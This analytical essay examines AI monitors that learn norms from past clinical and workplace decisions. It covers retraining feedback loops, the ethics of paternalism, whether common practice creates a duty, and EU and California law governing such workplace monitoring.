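Vaid recommends that health systems track the people affected by a model's predictions, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*. A hospital can then leave those people's records out when it retrains the model. In simulations by Adam and colleagues, dropping every patient the model had flagged worked better than the other methods they tried. Colacci and colleagues found that removing patients whose outcomes an alert might have changed could help. Vaid and colleagues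 found that such methods did not fully restore performance.

Dropping records can backfire for a monitor of conduct, because it flags only the patients who did not get the usual treatment. In the example at the start of this section, 80 of 100 patients got the drug unprompted, and alerts led doctors to give it to ten more:

| What the hospital does before retraining | Patients with the drug | Without it | Rate the model learns |
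|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the final records | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Drops patients whose doctors accepted an alert | 80 | 10 | 89% |
| Drops all patients with an alert | 80 | 0 | 100% |
| Uses each doctor's decision before the alert | 80 | 20 | 80% |

Only the last method recovers what doctors did on their own. It requires the software to save the original decision instead of overwriting it, which should be easy. But it can't undo what doctors have learned from earlier alerts, and some doctors might have corrected the omission later without help.

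### Reasons and outcomes

*Large Language Models for Adverse Drug Events* recommends recording whether clinicians accept or override each alert, so that false alerts can be used as training data. Clinicians' stated reasons would be more informative than their clicks, but those reasons are often unreliable. Acceptance can also be misleading. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* notes that close agreement between a model and its users may reflect either appropriate reliance or overreliance.

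Patients' outcomes could help a model to recognise a common mistake, but successful alerts change outcomes too. Ansari and colleagues propose a correction that adds back the harm that the alerts prevented:

corrected share of right alerts = observed share + (harm prevented per patient ÷ alerts per patient)

Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, 20 of those 100 deteriorate, and treatment prompted by the alerts prevents another 15 from deteriorating. The observed share of flagged patients who deteriorate is 20%. Adding the 15 whom treatment helped gives a corrected share of 0.20 + (0.015 ÷ 0.1) = 35%. In simulations, this method closely recovered the model's true performance.

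The number 15 is hard to find because nobody can observe which patients would have deteriorated without the alert. The hospital has to use a trial to estimate how well the treatment works, or use records in which sicker patients may get more treatment. If the records leave out something that affects both the treatment and the outcome, the correction will be wrong, and the hospital can't fully test for such omissions.

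### Retiring old data

Deleting old records lets a model adapt faster, but whether this helps depends on which records are contaminated. Hardt's formulas show the benefit when a model starts out wrong. Suppose each round brings equal amounts of data that the model has influenced and data that it hasn't. If the developer trains only on the latest round, the error halves each round, leaving about 0.1% of it after ten rounds. If the developer keeps all the data, including one initial round of bad data, about a third of the error remains after ten rounds.

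Adam and colleagues found the opposite in their simulation, where retraining on only the past year's records was one of the worst options. The oldest records predated the model's deployment and were clean, so deleting them left the model with only records it might have altered.

A hospital could therefore keep the records from before it installed the monitor and drop the ones that alerts have influenced. But the early records go out of date, so the hospital would still need a supply of recent decisions made without alerts.

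## Paternalism, the authority of a learned norm, and legal limits

A hospital or employer that solved all of these data problems would still have to justify monitoring competent adults. A common objection is that such monitoring is paternalistic. Whether it is depends on whom the monitoring protects and what happens after the system flags someone.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* treats interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy without their consent as paternalistic only if the sole reason is that person's own good. This condition matters because many rules protect both the people they restrict and others.

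Philosophers disagree about when paternalism is justified. In an example from John Stuart Mill, a man is about to cross a damaged bridge, and nobody there speaks his language. A soft paternalist would hold him back to find out whether he knows about the damage, but would let him cross if he knows and still wants to. A hard paternalist thinks it is sometimes right to hold him back even then. *Paternalism* (Arneson, 1998) gives two liberal objections to paternalism. It may do more harm than good in the long run, and people may have a right to run their own lives even when the results are bad.

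Some philosophers accept correcting a person's choice of means but not the person's goals. A monitoring system can rarely distinguish the two. A driver who skips a rest stop at 2 a.m. may have misjudged how tired he is, or may have decided that reaching a dying parent is worth the risk, and the steering data would look the same in either case.

### Drivers, doctors and office workers

Suppose the driver is alone on an empty road and the car sounds a chime because he seems drowsy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a warning label on cigarettes doesn't interfere with a smoker's liberty or autonomy. A chime is similar, so it isn't paternalistic if paternalism requires such interference. *Internal and External Paternalism* uses a broader definition that includes interference with someone's decision-making, and a loud, persistent alarm might qualify. Even so, a soft paternalist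 could accept the alarm, because sleepiness impairs the judgement a driver needs to notice that he is sleepy.

If the car slowed down and would not continue, it would interfere with the driver's liberty. Soft paternalism would justify this if he were too sleepy to make a voluntary choice, but not if he were only slightly tired, had understood the warning and wanted to go on. A driver who chose the feature when well rested has arguably consented to being stopped.

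On a busy road, or in a coach with 50 passengers, stopping the driver also protects other people. It isn't paternalism if the danger to them would justify it by itself. Suppose a lockout in private cars would save nine drivers and one bystander a year. Unless the drivers agreed to the lockout, someone who rejects paternalism can't count their lives in its favor, and has to decide whether saving the bystander justifies the inconvenience to everyone whose car stops.

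The tacrolimus alert isn't paternalistic towards the doctor, but a hospital can be paternalistic towards a patient by restricting the doctor. The encyclopedia gives the example of a ban on making cigarettes, which restricts manufacturers to protect smokers who have accepted the risk. Blocking an unusual prescription would be similar if the patient understood the risks and wanted the drug.

A learned norm can also lead doctors to pressure patients who refuse treatment. Suppose 80% of patients with a condition accept a drug and 20% decline it because of its side effects, but the database has no field for refusals. A system that flags a missing drug when similar patients have at least an 80% probability of taking it will flag every refusal as an omission. A doctor who keeps getting the alert may press the patient to reconsider. Adding a field for informed refusal would solve most of this problem.

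In *Computer knows best?* (2019), the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall discussed IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. She argued that medicine risks becoming more paternalistic again if such a system's value judgements are fixed and hidden, and she wanted systems that respond to each patient's goals. Ezio Di Nucci replied in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?* (2019) that McDougall had failed to distinguish advice from decisions, and had overlooked how learning from large amounts of data could make medicine more personal.

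Di Nucci is right that advice leaves the decision with the doctor and patient. But this matters less if the doctor must justify every departure from the advice, or if people find it hard to go against a recommendation once they have seen it, as prosecutors in Shanghai did. More data also won't reveal what patients want if the data contain only what doctors ordered.

An employer that flags slow typists is protecting its own profits, so this monitoring isn't paternalism either. It needs a justification based on fairness, privacy and what the staff agreed to, and their agreement counts for little if they would have lost their jobs by refusing. Some employers say they monitor staff to protect the staff's wellbeing, for instance by detecting burnout. If that is really the only reason, and the monitoring interferes with staff who haven't agreed to it, it is paternalism. One way to test the claim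 is to ask whether the employer would keep a tool that made people healthier but less productive.

### Warnings, records, reports and blocks

A warning is usually the easiest response to justify, because it leaves the choice to the person. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein define a nudge as an influence that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding anything or significantly changing people's incentives. Sunstein's examples include reminders, warnings and information about what similar people do.

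Critics object that some nudges exploit weaknesses in people's reasoning. An alert that 90% of colleagues would order a test gives a doctor weaker evidence for checking than an alert that a patient on heparin has falling platelets, and it adds pressure to conform. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses whether an electricity company that tells customers their neighbours' average consumption must also admit that it expects them to conform. The same question applies to Penda's rankings of its clinicians. Admitting this may not make a nudge much less effective, since the encyclopedia cites a study of end-of-life care in which a default option worked just as well when people knew why it was there.

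Recording a flag without showing it to the person doesn't affect their decision at the time. But people can't consent to a record they don't know about, and an employer can later use it for another purpose. Reporting the flag to a manager makes it risky for the person to ignore it, so the flag is no longer a nudge.

Blocking removes the choice, so it requires much more accurate flags. Let p be the share of flags that are right, h the harm avoided by blocking a wrong act, and c the harm done by blocking a sound one. Blocking does more good than harm only if

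p × h > (1 − p) × c

If 38% of flags are right, as in the earlier example of 10,000 orders, blocking flagged orders is justified only if a wrong order does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as blocking a sound one. If only 6% are right, a wrong order must do more than about 16 times as much harm. A warning takes only a few seconds of attention, so it may be worthwhile even when blocking on the same flag would do more harm than good.

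### Does common practice create a duty?

A doctor who sees an alert based on past orders may infer that because most doctors would give this drug here, they ought to give it too. David Hume complained in 1740 that writers on morality move from "is" to "ought" without explaining how. The doctor's inference needs another premise, for example that common practice is usually right, that it reflects people's views, or that consistency is valuable in itself.

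A once-common practice in cardiology is a good test of all of these. In the 1980s, doctors often gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because irregular beats were a sign of a higher risk of sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of the drugs with a placebo. Echt and colleagues reported in 1991 that 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo (3.5%). A monitor trained in a hospital where nearly everyone prescribed these drugs would have flagged the doctors who withheld them.

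Condorcet's jury theorem gives some mathematical support to the argument that common practice is evidence of what works. If 101 doctors decide independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if each has a 40% chance, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. The result also depends on the doctors deciding independently, and those who prescribed the heart drugs had mostly learned the same theory, so another thousand of them would have added very little evidence.

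Common practice is therefore better evidence when people quickly see the results of their mistakes. If doctors forget to prescribe tacrolimus after a transplant, the body may reject the organ, and the doctors can often work out why. But an individual doctor could not easily have noticed five extra deaths per 100 heart patients, because some of the patients would have died anyway.

Conduct isn't the same as approval, as the people who littered the parking garage showed. This weakens the argument that a system trained on thousands of decisions has, in a sense, consulted the people who made them. Nor did anyone consult the patients. Even if cardiologists had voted in 1985, they might well have favoured the drugs, and this would not have made the drugs any safer. Consultation matters more when agreement is part of what makes a standard right. Baseball's league could reasonably ask umpires and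 players where the strike zone should be, because there is no fact about it for them to get wrong.

Consistency matters most when people have a claim to equal treatment, as defendants do, or need to coordinate, as drivers do by keeping to the same side of the road. It matters less when the usual treatment is harmful. If alerts made care more consistent by raising the share of heart patients getting the drugs from 80% to 95%, then at the death rates in the trial, deaths per 1,000 patients would rise from about 74 to about 81.

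Judges have had to decide how much weight to give common practice. In 1928 two tugs off the American east coast lost their barges in a storm that radio forecasts had predicted. Most tug owners didn't supply radios at the time, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. Courts generally give more weight to common practice when judging doctors. A doctor with good reasons for an unusual treatment may still worry about how a log of ignored alerts would look in court.

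### Norms learned from punishment

*NormGym* and the work on Bayesian rule induction treat public punishment as evidence of a norm, so they don't rely on how common a behavior is. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave a reason for caution in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A gunman can force someone to hand over money, but the victim has no obligation to pay. Hart argued that when a group has a rule, its members think a breach justifies criticism and don't just predict that criticism will follow.

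If managers reprimand nurses who report medical errors, a system that learns from reprimands may learn that nurses shouldn't report errors. Its developers could ask nurses in confidence whether the reprimands were justified. Their answers would show whether they accept the rule, although a group can sincerely accept a bad rule.

People can also punish harmless conduct. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster et al., 2022) describes simulated agents that had to learn to avoid a poisonous berry. They learned better when other agents punished them for eating it. They did better still when a harmless berry was also taboo, because this gave them more practice at enforcing rules. The punishments helped the group, but someone who watched only the punishments couldn't have told which berry was poisonous.

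### Emotion recognition under the EU's AI Act

Legislators have mostly regulated how employers may use monitoring systems, rather than whether the norms behind them are right. The main rules stood as follows in early December 2026:

| Rule | Status |
|---|---|
| EU ban on inferring emotions at work | In force since 2 February 2025 |
| EU high-risk rules for monitoring workers | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
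| EU Platform Work Directive | National laws due by 2 December 2026; most countries late |
| California's SB 947, on discipline and dismissal | Signed; takes effect on 1 July 2027 |
| California's AB 1883, on emotion and neural data | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless the law sets another date |

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*. The ban covers use as well as sale, so it applies to employers too. One reason for the ban is the imbalance of power at work and in education, as stated in a part of the Act's preamble that DATUREX reproduces.

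The ban doesn't cover a lot of monitoring, as the official examples summarised in CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II* show. A call centre may not use voice recognition to track its employees' anger, but the ban doesn't apply to tracking its customers' anger. Software that infers emotions from written text is also outside the ban, because it doesn't use biometric data. The ban doesn't cover systems that detect physical states such as pain or fatigue, so an employer can still put a drowsiness camera in a delivery van. It also doesn't cover a system that only compares an employee's output with that of colleagues.

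### Monitoring as a high-risk use

The AI Act treats many other workplace monitors as high-risk, including AI systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. Its high-risk list also covers systems that help judges research the law and apply it to a case. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* requires high-risk systems to meet mandatory requirements, including suitable training data and human oversight, before they go on the market or into service. If a system keeps learning once in use, its developers must also reduce the risk of a feedback loop in which biased outputs affect later inputs. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system on them.

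An exemption especially relevant to learned norms can take a listed system out of the high-risk category if the system only detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions and isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. The Act's preamble gives the example of software that checks whether a teacher has departed from their usual grading pattern. The exemption does not apply if the system profiles people, which includes using personal data to evaluate someone's performance or behaviour at work. Many workplace monitors do this, so few are likely to qualify.

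Employers don't have to follow these high-risk rules yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as some medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The delay was partly because the technical standards weren't ready. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one of them, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date.

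Systems in use before the rules apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030. The provision doesn't specify whether retraining is a significant change. An employer could argue that retraining doesn't count, even though it can change whom the system flags.

### Couriers and the Platform Work Directive

The European Union's Platform Work Directive gives more detailed rights to people who find work through apps, such as couriers and taxi drivers. Companies must tell workers which actions they monitor and why, and must explain the main factors in automated decisions and how much each one counts. They may not process data about workers' emotional state or private conversations, or collect data on workers while they are neither working nor offering to work.

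Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account, and the company must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can then ask for a review and must get a substantiated written reply within two weeks. The staff who oversee these systems must have the authority to override automated decisions, and the company may not dismiss or discipline them for doing their job. This protection addresses a problem seen in Shanghai, where a prosecutor took less personal risk by following the software than by rejecting it.

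Suppose a company suspends a courier because her deliveries take 30% longer than other couriers'. She replies that her district has many tall buildings without lifts. The company must answer her properly, but the directive requires it to correct the decision only if the decision infringed her rights. If the comparison was unfair but lawful, the company may explain the decision well and still keep her suspended.

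Many workers don't have these rights yet, because each EU country must first put the directive into national law. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reported on 1 December that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so. Two days later, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026) put the number at four. Hungary was not among them, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). A courier in Hungary generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company.

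### State laws in the United States

California has gone further than most American states. Its governor signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026. The act bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). If an employer relies mainly on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision with other information, such as managers' evaluations or personnel files. The employer must also give the worker written notice, a description of the data used, and the name of someone who can explain the decision, according to Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*.

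Corroboration helps only if the other evidence is independent of the flags. A manager who has seen months of flags may write a worse evaluation because of them, and the employer could then cite that evaluation to support the flags. The law covers discipline and dismissal, so it may not apply to flags that lead only to closer supervision.

AB 1883, signed the same day, restricts AI that infers employees' emotions or collects data from their nervous systems. Like the EU's ban, it does not cover most monitoring, and HR Dive notes that employers may still use surveillance tools to ensure safety. *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026) reports that another new law keeps licensed health workers as the decision makers in clinical settings. Alerts that a doctor can override fit this law better than automatic blocks do.

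Other states have relied more on disclosure. Colorado will require employers to tell workers about the AI tools that guide hiring, promotion and firing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Colorado Joins States Favoring AI Disclosure Over Audit Mandates* (2026). MultiState's *AI Hiring Laws by State See Major Progress This Year* adds that Colorado employers must explain adverse outcomes.

### Contesting the norm itself

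These laws mainly help people challenge decisions made about them. A worker may be able to show that the data were wrong, or that no human properly reviewed the decision. Under the AI Act, people will also be able to ask what role a high-risk system played in a decision that significantly affects them. It is much harder to challenge the learned norm on the grounds that what most people do is wrong.

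The laws do rule out some bad norms. The Platform Work Directive forbids companies from using monitoring in ways that put undue pressure on workers or endanger their health. If couriers usually meet their delivery times only by running red lights, a company that penalises the slower ones may break this rule. The directive also requires companies to evaluate, at least every two years, how automated decisions affect working conditions and equal treatment. The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to check their data for biases that could lead to discrimination or harm people's health or safety. California's SB 947 barred employers from using these systems to violate labour, safety or civil rights laws, in the version analysed in June (California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment, *SB 947*, 2026).

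None of these laws appears to contain a general requirement to show that a learned norm is right. Suppose a pharmacy chain flags staff who spend longer than usual with customers, and one pharmacist is slow because she explains each drug to elderly patients. The norm may be safe, lawful and free of discrimination, yet still discourage good work. She could ask for an explanation, but the chain could accurately answer that she takes longer than her colleagues without showing that she should work faster.

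Lawmakers have good reasons not to go much further. Courts are badly placed to decide how long a conversation in a pharmacy should take, and employers have always been free to set foolish written rules. But unlike a written rule, which somebody had to choose and can be asked to defend, a learned norm can take effect without anyone having decided that it is a good one. The AI Act partly addresses this by requiring developers of high-risk systems to consider what their data are supposed to measure. A law could also require the employer to name a manager who has approved the norm and can give a reason for it other than that most people already follow it.
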